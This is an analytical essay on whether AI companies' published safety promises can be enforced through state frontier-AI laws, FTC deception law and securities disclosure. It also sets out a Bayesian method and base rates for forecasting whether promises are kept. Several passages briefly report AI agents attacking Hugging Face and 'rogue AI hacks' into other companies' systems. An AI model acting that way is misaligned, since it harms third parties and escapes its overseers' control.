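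This record only partly supports Lévesque's conclusion. Market pressure decided most of the structural disputes at OpenAI, where investors got the profit cap removed. But the nonprofit kept control because officials outside the company could block what investors wanted. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to a safeguard when its enforcer doesn't depend on the company for a salary, shares or a board seat.

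OpenAI's planned share sale, reportedly due in 2027 or sooner, will put pressure on its remaining safeguards. New investors may ask for stock that lets them vote on directors, and creating it would require the foundation's written approval. Nine of the eleven people deciding whether to approve it would also be directors of the company selling the shares.

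## Laws that make published statements enforceable

Two attorneys general had power over OpenAI under charity law, but holding Anthropic, Google or Meta to their statements depends on laws that apply to ordinary businesses. State transparency laws require AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Consumer law protects users from misleading claims about a product, and securities law protects investors from misleading claims about the company.

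### State laws on safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A developer is large if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

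The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. California does not set the thresholds or choose the safeguards, so what the state can enforce depends on what the company writes. The state can enforce "we will not release a model above this score", but a company can also cover a subject by writing "we will consider outside testing", which leaves it almost nothing to violate.

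To win a case, the attorney general has to show that the company is large enough, that its framework contained the rule at the time, and that the company did not follow it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* doesn't require proof of harm or bad intent. The law would now cover a rule like xAI's limit on lying. If xAI released a large enough model today that lied more often than its published maximum, the state could sue using only the model's lying rate and that maximum.

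SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the company is following its framework. This prohibition does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception is broad. For example, Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2 did not mention that the judgment was close, but the company could point to a central estimate just below 2.

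New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks the three laws are similar enough to work as a national standard.

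| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
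| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

An employee who took a job because of a safety framework, or a customer who relied on one, can't sue under any of these laws.

#### Rewriting the framework

A company can still change its framework at any time. All three laws require it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but none requires advance notice. Read literally, they let a company drop a safeguard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. A court might decide that the old version binds the company until the new one is published, but the laws don't settle this. Anthropic goes further than the laws require by promising to publish changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day they take effect.

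The duty to give reasons still helps anyone keeping a record. A company would now risk a fine if it changed its safety framework as quietly as OpenAI and Google dropped their military limits.

#### What Illinois auditors can see

Most outside checks on earlier promises failed because nobody independent could see what was happening inside the companies. Illinois addresses this by requiring large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the findings. It must let the auditor see unredacted documents, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

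The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied and describes any material departures. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The White House accord doesn't require publication, so the auditors that its signatories agreed to hire by the end of 2026 could work entirely in private.

#### Sixteen minutes of revenue

According to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance*, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Over 181 days, that is about $62,500 a minute, so Anthropic takes in the maximum California fine in 16 minutes and the $3 million fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois in 48 minutes. Illinois also charges $1,000 a day, about one second of Anthropic's revenue, for operating without a required disclosure statement.

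Legislators had considered larger fines. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. New York made the same cut for a first violation and reduced the fine for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even $30 million would equal eight hours of Anthropic's revenue. A court would have to find 90 separate violations of SB 53 for the fines to equal one day of the company's revenue.

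$P$ is therefore close to zero in the condition for keeping a promise, so almost all the deterrence has to come from $R$, the loss of reputation. That loss could be considerable. A court's finding that a company broke its own safety rules would carry more weight with business customers than an accusation by a watchdog group, and a lawsuit would let the attorney general demand internal documents. The loss would be smaller for a company with few business customers.

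#### Accusations and official action

In February 2026 the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread its framework. The company said the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had tried to clarify the framework's wording in the safety report published with the model (Fortune, 2026).

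Before SB 53, a disagreement like this could go on indefinitely, because nobody had the authority to decide what the framework meant. Now a court can decide, but only if the attorney general, Rob Bonta, brings the case. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) stresses that the choices California makes in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One of those choices is how strictly to read a company's unclear sentences. If the state accepts an explanation the company first gives on release day, every framework becomes easier to evade.

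Bonta has taken more interest in OpenAI since its agents attacked Hugging Face. He told Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), published at the end of September, describes a formal investigation of the attack and wider monitoring of whether AI companies are obeying California's laws. The subpoena demands evidence and is not a finding that OpenAI broke any law.

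SB 53 did not cover the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. The definitions probably explain the gap. The law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also made some incidents reportable only if they cause actual harm. If a model breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the incident can easily fall below these limits. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, so their laws could also miss a similar attack.

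That gap concerns reporting, so OpenAI could still have broken SB 53 if its framework contained rules on testing models internally and its staff ignored them.

### Consumer law and deceptive claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, enforces a much older ban on deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) requires the agency to show that a company made a claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect which products people buy or how they use them. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

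Vague praise usually escapes. If a company calls its chatbot thoughtful or says it cares deeply about safety, a reasonable customer doesn't treat this as a fact to rely on, and nobody could prove it false. Lawyers call such language puffery. Applying the test to statements about advertising shows how much the wording matters:

| Statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Altman: "I hate ads" | A matter of taste, so not deceptive |
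| OpenAI: "we never sell your data to advertisers" | Deceptive if untrue |
| OpenAI: ads "do not influence the answers" | Deceptive if untrue, but hard to prove |
| Anthropic: "Claude will remain ad-free" | Deceptive if Anthropic had already decided otherwise, or kept repeating it after changing its mind |

As the last row suggests, a company that sincerely changes its plans has not necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC is stricter when the change affects information people have already handed over. In 2004 it took action against Gateway Learning, an educational products company that had promised not to share customers' details. The company later rewrote its policy and applied the new version to details it had collected under the old one.

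Consumer law is poorly suited to enforcing promises to pause. Few people choose a chatbot based on what its maker would do about a dangerous model two years later, so the FTC might struggle to show that such a promise was material. Claims about privacy, children's safety or advertising are easier cases.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It usually obtains an order against the practice and can seek large penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of misleading users about privacy, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order. Anthropic would need about eight weeks to earn $5 billion, compared with 16 minutes to earn the amount of the fine in SB 53.

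#### The FTC's investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer over potential risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer protection violations but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

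The other details come from one unnamed person quoted by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to this source, the agency sent the demands on 14 October, and each runs to more than 50 pages. They ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The source also said the FTC planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations.

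If the FTC did ask for marketing materials, it may be comparing what the companies told customers with what their staff knew, as it would in a deception case. But the agency can also act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm consumers can't reasonably avoid. An unfairness case doesn't depend on what a company said, so the investigation could lead to a lawsuit that doesn't test any of the companies' promises.

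On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Bonta filed his own suit in mid-November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. Rules against deception and public nuisance long predate SB 53, so a coder should read the complaint before counting his suit as enforcement of the new law.

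### Securities law and the S-1

A company becomes much more liable for its statements when it first sells shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact on the day it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Buyers don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them, and most don't have to show they read the registration statement.

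Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100 each, and the price falls to $70 after the public learns that a statement was false. If the company proves that $20 of the fall had other causes, it owes buyers who still hold the shares $10 per share, or $1 billion in total. The directors who sign the filing can also be personally liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

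The version of a registration statement that counts is the one in force when the registration takes effect. The cover of the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

#### Statements about the future

Since 1995, federal law has protected listed companies from many lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they add meaningful warnings. This is why Alphabet opens its earnings calls with a cautionary notice. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, so Anthropic can't rely on it for its S-1.

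Courts still give a new issuer some protection. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, specific warnings alongside a forecast can keep it from being misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The company may still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts that undermined the basis for it.

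A statement of intent gets similar treatment. If the final S-1 said that Anthropic intended to keep Claude free of ads, and ads appeared two years later, buyers would have to show that the company didn't have that intention on the effective date or was concealing a reason to doubt it. Securities law therefore tests whether a promise was honest when the company made it, but does little to make the company keep it.

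#### Ninety pages of warnings

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to 90 pages (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*) and 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing for its own share sale (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In it, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

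Such warnings protect the company because an investor who has read about a risk can hardly claim that the company failed to disclose it. This makes them weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Lawyers would advise including remote risks as well as likely ones, because omitting a risk could cost the company far more than adding a page.

The protection has a limit, because courts have allowed claims against companies that said a risk "may" happen when it already had. Anthropic removed one such "may" in November, when it amended its S-1 to say that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. If it had left the word in the final version, investors could have argued that the warning was misleading. The Responsible Scaling Policy would not have required Anthropic to update a sentence written for investors, so securities law may have produced the plainest public statement yet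 on the subject.

#### From a public appeal to a filing

The S-1 presents "pacing the frontier", the slowdown Amodei called for in September, differently from his public appeal. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic would accept evaluators working inside the company whatever others do, but would adopt the rest only if the industry did too. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

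Amodei had never promised to slow down alone, so this isn't a reversal. But someone who knew only the September appeal might expect Anthropic to hold back from automating its research, while an investor reading the filing would expect the opposite. A forecaster should give more weight to the filing, because the company could face a claim for damages if it overstated its restraint there.

The filing also contains language too vague to bind anyone. The cover describes Anthropic's legal form as consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility, but doesn't name anything the company will do. Courts usually dismiss investors' claims over such general statements, for much the same reason that the FTC ignores puffery.

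### Leaders' warnings as evidence against them

Warnings that protect a company from lawsuits by its investors can help other people sue it. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want the court to block development of more advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

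The non-profits can use the warnings to argue that the companies knew of the danger and carried on, without having to prove that anyone broke a promise. The companies can answer that a warning about what AI might do is a prediction, and that thinking a risk is possible doesn't make it unfair to develop the technology. They will probably also dispute the plaintiffs' standing, or legal right to bring the claim. Since 2004, private parties suing under California's main unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it spent staff time responding to a threat.

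A judge is unlikely to halt an entire industry's research on this basis. But a court order to stop would cost each company far more than a $1 million fine, so even a small chance of one could affect what its executives say. The easiest precaution is to stop talking publicly about catastrophe, which would leave the public knowing less about risks that executives still took seriously in private.

### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

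The same worry applies to promises. If a company can be fined for breaking a rule in its framework, its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will" with "we would consider". Anthropic already says in its policy that it "would strongly consider pausing".

Judging by the dates, the law doesn't seem to explain most of this softening. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both added exceptions for competitors' behaviour in the first four months of 2025, before California passed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but one of its senior staff had been arguing for the change since about February 2025. Anthropic did not give liability as a main reason, but a company would not readily admit to fearing it, so it may still have been a smaller cause.

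The way companies organise their documents is better evidence for the objection. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It can now put rules it is sure of keeping in the framework and more ambitious ones in the policy. The attorney general could argue that the policy counts as a framework too, because the legal definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Until a court decides, a reader should check which document contains a promise before assuming that the state can enforce it. OpenAI's narrow reading of its own rules after the GPT-5.3-Codex release also suggests that unclear wording becomes more useful to a company once breaking a rule can lead to a fine.

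The main reply is that fewer promises can be more informative. Suppose that 6 of 20 companies would really pause. If there is no penalty for breaking a promise, all 6 promise to pause, and so do 12 of the other 14, so only a third of the promises are reliable. Now suppose that liability stops 11 companies from promising, 1 that would have paused and 10 that would not. That leaves 7 promises, of which 5 (71%) are reliable. The careful company that no longer promises may still pause, and legislators are much less likely to trust the wrong company.

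Making published statements enforceable deters insincere ones only if the penalty is large enough. A fine worth 16 minutes of revenue may be too small, and the law would then mostly change how lawyers word the statements. The penalties for misleading investors are large enough, and Mowshowitz found that in its S-1, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. That would be a bad result if filing the S-1 had made the company less careful, but if it only led Anthropic to describe more accurately how careful it already was, forecasters are better off.

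Liability can make companies more honest about their plans, but it doesn't ensure that the plans are good. A company that is free to write its own rules can comply with all three state laws by promising very little, so a legislature that wants a particular safeguard has to write it into the law.

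## Turning a statement into a probability

A legislature deciding whether to write a safeguard into law needs to know how likely companies are to provide it anyway. "Fairly likely" is too vague to help, since one person may mean 55% by it and another 80%. A forecaster can turn a statement into a number in five steps:

1. Write a question with a date and a rule for deciding the answer.
2. Estimate the chance of the event before considering the statement, from the company's incentives and from how often similar things happen. This estimate is the prior.
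3. Convert the prior to odds and multiply by the statement's likelihood ratio.
4. Do the same for each later act or statement that adds something new.
5. Score the forecast when the date arrives.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 60% is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The third step is then

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence if the event is coming})}{P(\text{evidence if it is not})}.$$

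### Writing the question

"Will Google put ads in Gemini?" is too vague to settle. Google might announce ads and then delay them, or show them in only one country, and it's unclear whether either would count. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price of a bet approximates the event's probability, faced the same problem with ads in ChatGPT. Accrue's *GPT ads by...?* reproduces Polymarket's rule, under which a release limited to one region or group of users would count, but an announcement or a closed test would not.

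That detail decided one of the bets. OpenAI announced its ads in January 2026 but first showed them in February. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trades, lists the bet on ads by 31 January as a No and the bet on ads by 31 March as a Yes.

A similar question for Google would be whether the Gemini app will show paid ads to members of the public in any country by 31 December 2027. The rule should say that ads in Google's search products don't count. As of 6 December 2026 the app had none, according to Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*

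Questions about motives are harder to settle. In early 2026 a user of Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, wanted to know whether OpenAI saw ads as a core business or a stopgap. Nobody can observe that directly, but a forecaster could ask whether the free version of ChatGPT will still carry ads on a given date.

### Base rates from elections and climate targets

Nobody has a large, unbiased sample of AI companies' promises. The study of the White House commitments covers one set of promises and measures only public evidence of compliance. Forecasters therefore have to borrow base rates from fields with longer records.

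#### Election pledges

Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, studied more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if it named an action or outcome that a researcher could check. A pledge could use "we support" as well as "we will", but a promise to show "respect for families" did not count. They then looked for evidence of fulfillment in laws, decrees and budgets.

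The detailed figures come from the article's accepted manuscript, which has a slightly smaller sample. Thomson and colleagues found that parties that entered government at least partly kept 59% of their 8,547 pledges. British single-party majority governments kept 86% by the same measure. After allowing for other factors such as economic growth, the odds of a coalition party keeping a pledge were only about a third of those for a party governing alone with a majority.

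Pledges to leave things as they were did best, at 89% of 755. Without them, the overall figure falls to 56%.

Some pledges also come true without any effort from the party that made them. In Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, sometimes because the government had promised the same thing.

These rates are a doubtful guide to AI companies. A governing party often fails to keep a pledge because a coalition partner blocks it, while a company's leaders can usually do what they said if they want to, so AI companies should do better than 59%. But parties also face voters on a known date, with opponents eager to list their broken pledges, and AI companies face nothing so regular. The 59% also includes partly kept pledges, so it overstates how often promises are kept in full.

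The 89% for governments' promises not to change something may not apply to AI companies, even though many of their promises are of this kind, such as keeping Claude free of ads. A government can keep such a promise by doing nothing and may need a new law to break it, but executives can change a product policy in a day, and their competitors may give them a reason to.

#### Emissions targets

Companies' climate targets are a closer comparison to AI executives' statements of intent, because they are voluntary and a firm's own managers decide how hard to try to meet them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms with targets due in 2020. The study used firms' answers to an annual survey by CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered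 most of a firm's emissions of the relevant type.

| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported reaching the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it before the end | 320 | 30.7% |

Firms met 88% of the targets with a reported outcome (633 of 721), but that figure excludes the targets that vanished. Where a vanished target was for total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the outcome from the firm's own data, and 63.2% of those firms would have missed. If the same share applies to all the vanished targets, firms met about 72% of all targets. The base rate is therefore between 61% and 72%, depending on whether a target that a firm met but stopped mentioning counts as kept.

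Finnair is one of the firms that stopped mentioning a target. Its financial statements for 2020 did not mention the climate goal due that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set new goals for 2025 and 2045 instead.

Firms suffered little for missing their targets. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, shareholder proposals or the tone of news coverage. Yet firms had gained better coverage and higher environmental ratings when they announced the targets. Two of the three firms in the news, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, had headlines about their failures, and their shares then did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected over about ten days, though two cases are weak evidence. All three firms had admitted missing their targets,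 so firms had a clear incentive to keep quiet about a failure.

Newer targets seem to be holding up better. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that companies, countries and regions were mostly sticking to their net-zero targets and that rollbacks "remain the exception". Many of those targets are not due for decades, so most of these promises are "kept so far" at best.

Climate targets may make AI promises look too reliable. The firms in the survey that set targets reported their own results, and they were larger and had better environmental records than the other firms. Emissions also fall gradually, so a firm can see that it is falling behind and adjust, while a promise to withhold a dangerous model depends on one expensive decision. On the other hand, reporters watch OpenAI much more closely than a typical manufacturer. Jiang and colleagues found that firms with more media coverage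 of their emissions met more of their targets, though this doesn't prove the coverage was the cause.

For an AI company's promise with a clear deadline and a moderate cost, 60–70% is a reasonable starting point. This figure is for promises that companies have already made, so it includes whatever information a promise provides. Also applying a likelihood ratio for the promise would count that information twice. The ratio should instead be applied to a prior for the event itself, as in the example below.

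### Ads in Gemini, with illustrative numbers

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Two of the six chatbots Zoltan lists, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, show ads in the conversation, which suggests a starting probability of about a third for Gemini. Google already sells ads in its AI search answers and has many users who pay nothing, so suppose a forecaster raises the prior for ads in the Gemini app by the end of 2027 to 60%.

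Google's executives then say they have "no plans". If ads are coming, there is a 70% chance they would say this, because the plan may not exist yet or may still be secret. If ads are not coming, the chance is 90%. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, so the odds fall from 1.5 to 1.17. The statement therefore lowers the probability of ads by only six points, from 60% to 54%.

Google later posts a job listing for an engineering director to build ads into the app. Suppose the chance of such a listing is 50% if ads are coming by the deadline and 5% if they are not. The ratio is 10, which raises the odds to 11.7 and the probability to 92%.

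Suppose Google replaced "no plans" with a promise that would be very expensive to break, such as a contract to refund every subscriber if ads appear. If Google would make that promise 5% of the time when ads were coming and 50% of the time when they were not, the ratio is 0.1, and the 60% prior drops to 13%. If the job listing then appeared, it would cancel the effect of the promise and return the forecast to 60%.

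| Prior | After "no plans" | After "no plans" and the listing | After the costly promise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34% | 84% | 6% |
| 60% | 54% | 92% | 13% |
| 80% | 76% | 97% | 29% |

The forecast depends more on the weaker-looking inputs than on the prior. If companies that never launch ads post such listings 15% of the time instead of 5%, the final figure with the 60% prior is 80% instead of 92%. If they post them 25% of the time, the figure is 70%. Nobody has counted how often companies post listings for a project and then drop it, so a cautious forecaster might stop at 80%. If a company planning ads would make the costly promise 20% of the time, perhaps because the refund is small, the promise lowers the forecast only to 38%.

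The 13% implies an 87% chance that Google will keep the costly promise, well above the 61–72% base rate for climate targets. Part of the gap is justified because those targets ran for more than three years, while this promise has to last little more than one. The refund has to account for the rest, so a forecaster should read the contract before using the 5%.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

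Multiplying the ratios is correct only when each statement adds new evidence. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google repeated its December "no plans" answer on 14 January 2026. Hassabis gave the same answer six days later. The second and third statements should barely count because they repeat the first. Applying the 0.78 ratio to all three would cut the forecast too far, from 60% to 41%.

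News reports can cause the same error in the other direction. Horne and Dosi both wrote about the same Gemini job listing, which Dosi says the Bureau of Investigative Journalism uncovered. Treating their articles as separate evidence would push the forecast from 92% to 99%.

### How reversal becomes more likely with time

A promise without an end date has to survive every year. If the chance of reversal is $h$ in each year, the chance that the company has reversed by year $t$ is

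$$1-(1-h)^t.$$

If a company has a 10% chance each year of breaking a promise it has kept so far, the chance that it will have broken the promise is 27% after three years, 41% after five and 65% after ten. A forecaster who says a company will "probably" keep a promise should therefore say for how long.

A company can change a promise years after making it, as Google did with Gmail. In June 2017 Google said that the content of people's Gmail "will not be used or scanned for any ads personalization", as quoted in MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026), and it repeated this in 2021. In October 2026 it added an exception to its privacy policy for people who choose to make their data available to other Google services. Google still doesn't use the content for targeted ads by default, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026). The promise would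 have been judged "kept so far" for nine years, but it no longer holds in full for users who connect their accounts.

The yearly chance of reversal is rarely constant. Soon after OpenAI announced its ads, University of Sydney (2026) asked whether the company's voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to its business. A forecaster who shares that worry could put the chance of reversal at 5% in the first year, 15% in the second and 30% in the third, which gives 43% over the three years. A new chief executive or a share sale could also justify a higher figure for a particular year.

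The longer a company has kept a promise, the more likely it can also be to keep it for another year. Suppose half of all companies making a certain promise are sincere and reverse at a rate of 2% a year, while the other half reverse at 30%. The average reversal rate is 16% at first. After three years, 73% of the companies still keeping the promise are sincere, and the average rate has fallen to about 9.5%. This reasoning holds only if the companies had some temptation to break the promise during those years.

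When an event has a deadline, the forecast should also fall as time passes without it. For example, the 92% forecast for ads in Gemini by the end of 2027 should fall to 85% if half the period passes without ads. This assumes that, if ads do start by the deadline, they are equally likely to start at any time before it.

### Promises that apply only under a condition

A promise to pause if a model becomes dangerous needs three probabilities: that the condition arises, that the company doesn't use an exit clause, and that it then pauses. If the chances are 30%, 50% and 60%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all three is 9%.

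| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| No dangerous model appears | 70% |
| One appears and the company uses the exit clause | 15% |
| One appears and the company pauses | 9% |
| One appears and the company breaks the promise | 6% |

The company has a 94% chance of never breaking its word. But a legislator should plan around the chance that the public gets the promised pause if a dangerous model appears, which is only 30% (9 out of 30).

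For a conditional statement, it helps to write one question about whether the condition will arise and another about what the company will do if it does, and to cancel the second if the condition never arises. Someone other than the company should decide whether the condition has arisen.

Questions also need a rule for what happens if their premise stops being true. On 21 November 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, RyanBeck (2023) opened a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when Altman and Brockman would release an AI model or a new feature. Altman returned to OpenAI the next day, and Metaculus annulled the question a week later, presumably because of his return.

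### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

On 15 January 2026, Polymarket's traders gave ads in ChatGPT by 31 March a 37% chance, according to Dalal (2026), in *OpenAI Ads Possible In Q1, Polymarket Says*. The ads appeared in time, so the score is

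$$(0.37-1)^2\approx0.40.$$

The traders did worse here than someone who says 50% to everything, who would score 0.25 each time. This doesn't show that 37% was a foolish estimate, because events with a 37% chance happen more than a third of the time. Scores are informative only when averaged over many questions and compared with the average score from using a simple base rate on the same questions.

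These are the outcomes of questions on the two best-documented cases, ads in ChatGPT and OpenAI's return to open weights. The Manifold figures date from spring 2025, around the time Altman announced his plan for an open model.

| Question | Traders' estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: ChatGPT ads by 31 December 2025 | Close to 0% in the last trades | No |
| Polymarket: by 31 January 2026 | Close to 0% in the last trades | No |
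| Polymarket: by 31 March 2026 | 37% on 15 January | Yes |
| Manifold: open OpenAI model before June 2025 | 59% | No |
| Manifold: before August 2025 | 79% | No |
| Manifold: before September 2025 | 87% | Yes |

Traders in Manifold's *When will OpenAI release an open source model?* correctly believed Altman would follow through, but they were wrong about the timing. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August (Fortune, 2025), missing the August deadline by less than a week. The traders' estimates were also inconsistent. They put the chance of a release before November at 84% and before September at 87%, although any release before September also comes before November.

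A related Manifold question, *Next model open sourced by OpenAI?*, listed nine existing models and "Other", and "Other" won. A question with a list of options needs an "Other" because a company can do what its leader hinted at in a way that nobody listed.

Dalal wrote that OpenAI was reportedly set to burn more than $17 billion in 2026 and badly needed new income. The 37% suggests that traders either gave that need little weight or doubted that OpenAI could launch within eleven weeks. They underestimated the chance of ads and overestimated the chance of an early open-weights release. Six bets on two events can't establish a pattern, and none of them was directly about whether a leader would keep a promise. A forecasting site could fill that gap by opening a question for each date in the White House accord.

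### When a policymaker can rely on a promise

The probability that a company will keep a promise is only half of the decision. The other half is what each mistake would cost. Let $q$ be the chance that the company keeps its promise, $H$ the harm if it doesn't and no rule exists, and $C$ the cost of a rule that would prevent the harm. Relying on the promise is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-q)H<C.$$

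Suppose a rule costs 10 and a broken promise would cause harm of 50. The legislature should rely on the promise only if it is more than 80% likely to hold. If the harm is 1,000, the threshold rises to 99%. A promise that is 61% likely to hold, the rate for climate targets, is good enough only when the harm is less than about 2.6 times the cost of the rule.

A legislature may accept a promise in place of a rule when the harm from a breach would be modest and reversible, outsiders would quickly notice the breach, and the legislature could still act afterwards. OpenAI's promise to label ads in ChatGPT meets all three conditions, since any user can see an unlabelled ad and the company can correct it within days. Promises to stop work on a dangerous model fail the first condition and probably the third. The legislature should write a rule for those cases, even if it trusts the people who made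 the promises.

Many promises fall between these cases, and a policymaker can ask for whatever is missing.

| Weakness of the promise | What to ask for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It has no date | A deadline | OpenAI's plan to disclose more incidents |
| Outsiders can't see whether the company keeps it | An independent auditor | OpenAI's 20% of compute for safety research |
| Outsiders can see a breach but can't act on it | A penalty | xAI's limit on lying, before state laws applied |
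| The company can rewrite it without warning | Notice before any change takes effect | Safety frameworks |

A deadline should come with a duty to report the result, even if the company has dropped the promise. Jiang and colleagues found that 34% of firms' targets vanished in countries that require some environmental disclosure, compared with 22% elsewhere. The countries differ in other ways, but one explanation the researchers suggest is that firms under more pressure find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to report missing it. A rule that covers only current targets would still let firms do this. The researchers propose fixed announcement dates, like those for company earnings, so that journalists and investors know when to look.

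Lu, one of the three, told Trellis that financial reporting works because it combines agreed standards, legal enforcement and discussion by independent experts. Without a standard, an auditor has nothing definite to check, so the White House task force has reason to decide what counts as a working control before the first audits.

The earlier condition for keeping a promise also shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose breaking a promise would earn a company $100 million and cost it $30 million in reputation, and the company expects a one-in-five chance of enforcement. The penalty then has to exceed $350 million to deter it. If an auditor raises that chance to four in five, $90 million is enough. Where a legislature can't pass large fines, better detection can partly substitute for them.

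A government can also prepare a law that takes effect only if the company breaks its promise. This keeps most of the benefit of waiting and avoids losing a year or two if the company backs out. The trigger should be something an official can verify, such as a missing audit report on a fixed date. Otherwise, arguing over whether the company broke its word will take up the time the law was meant to save.

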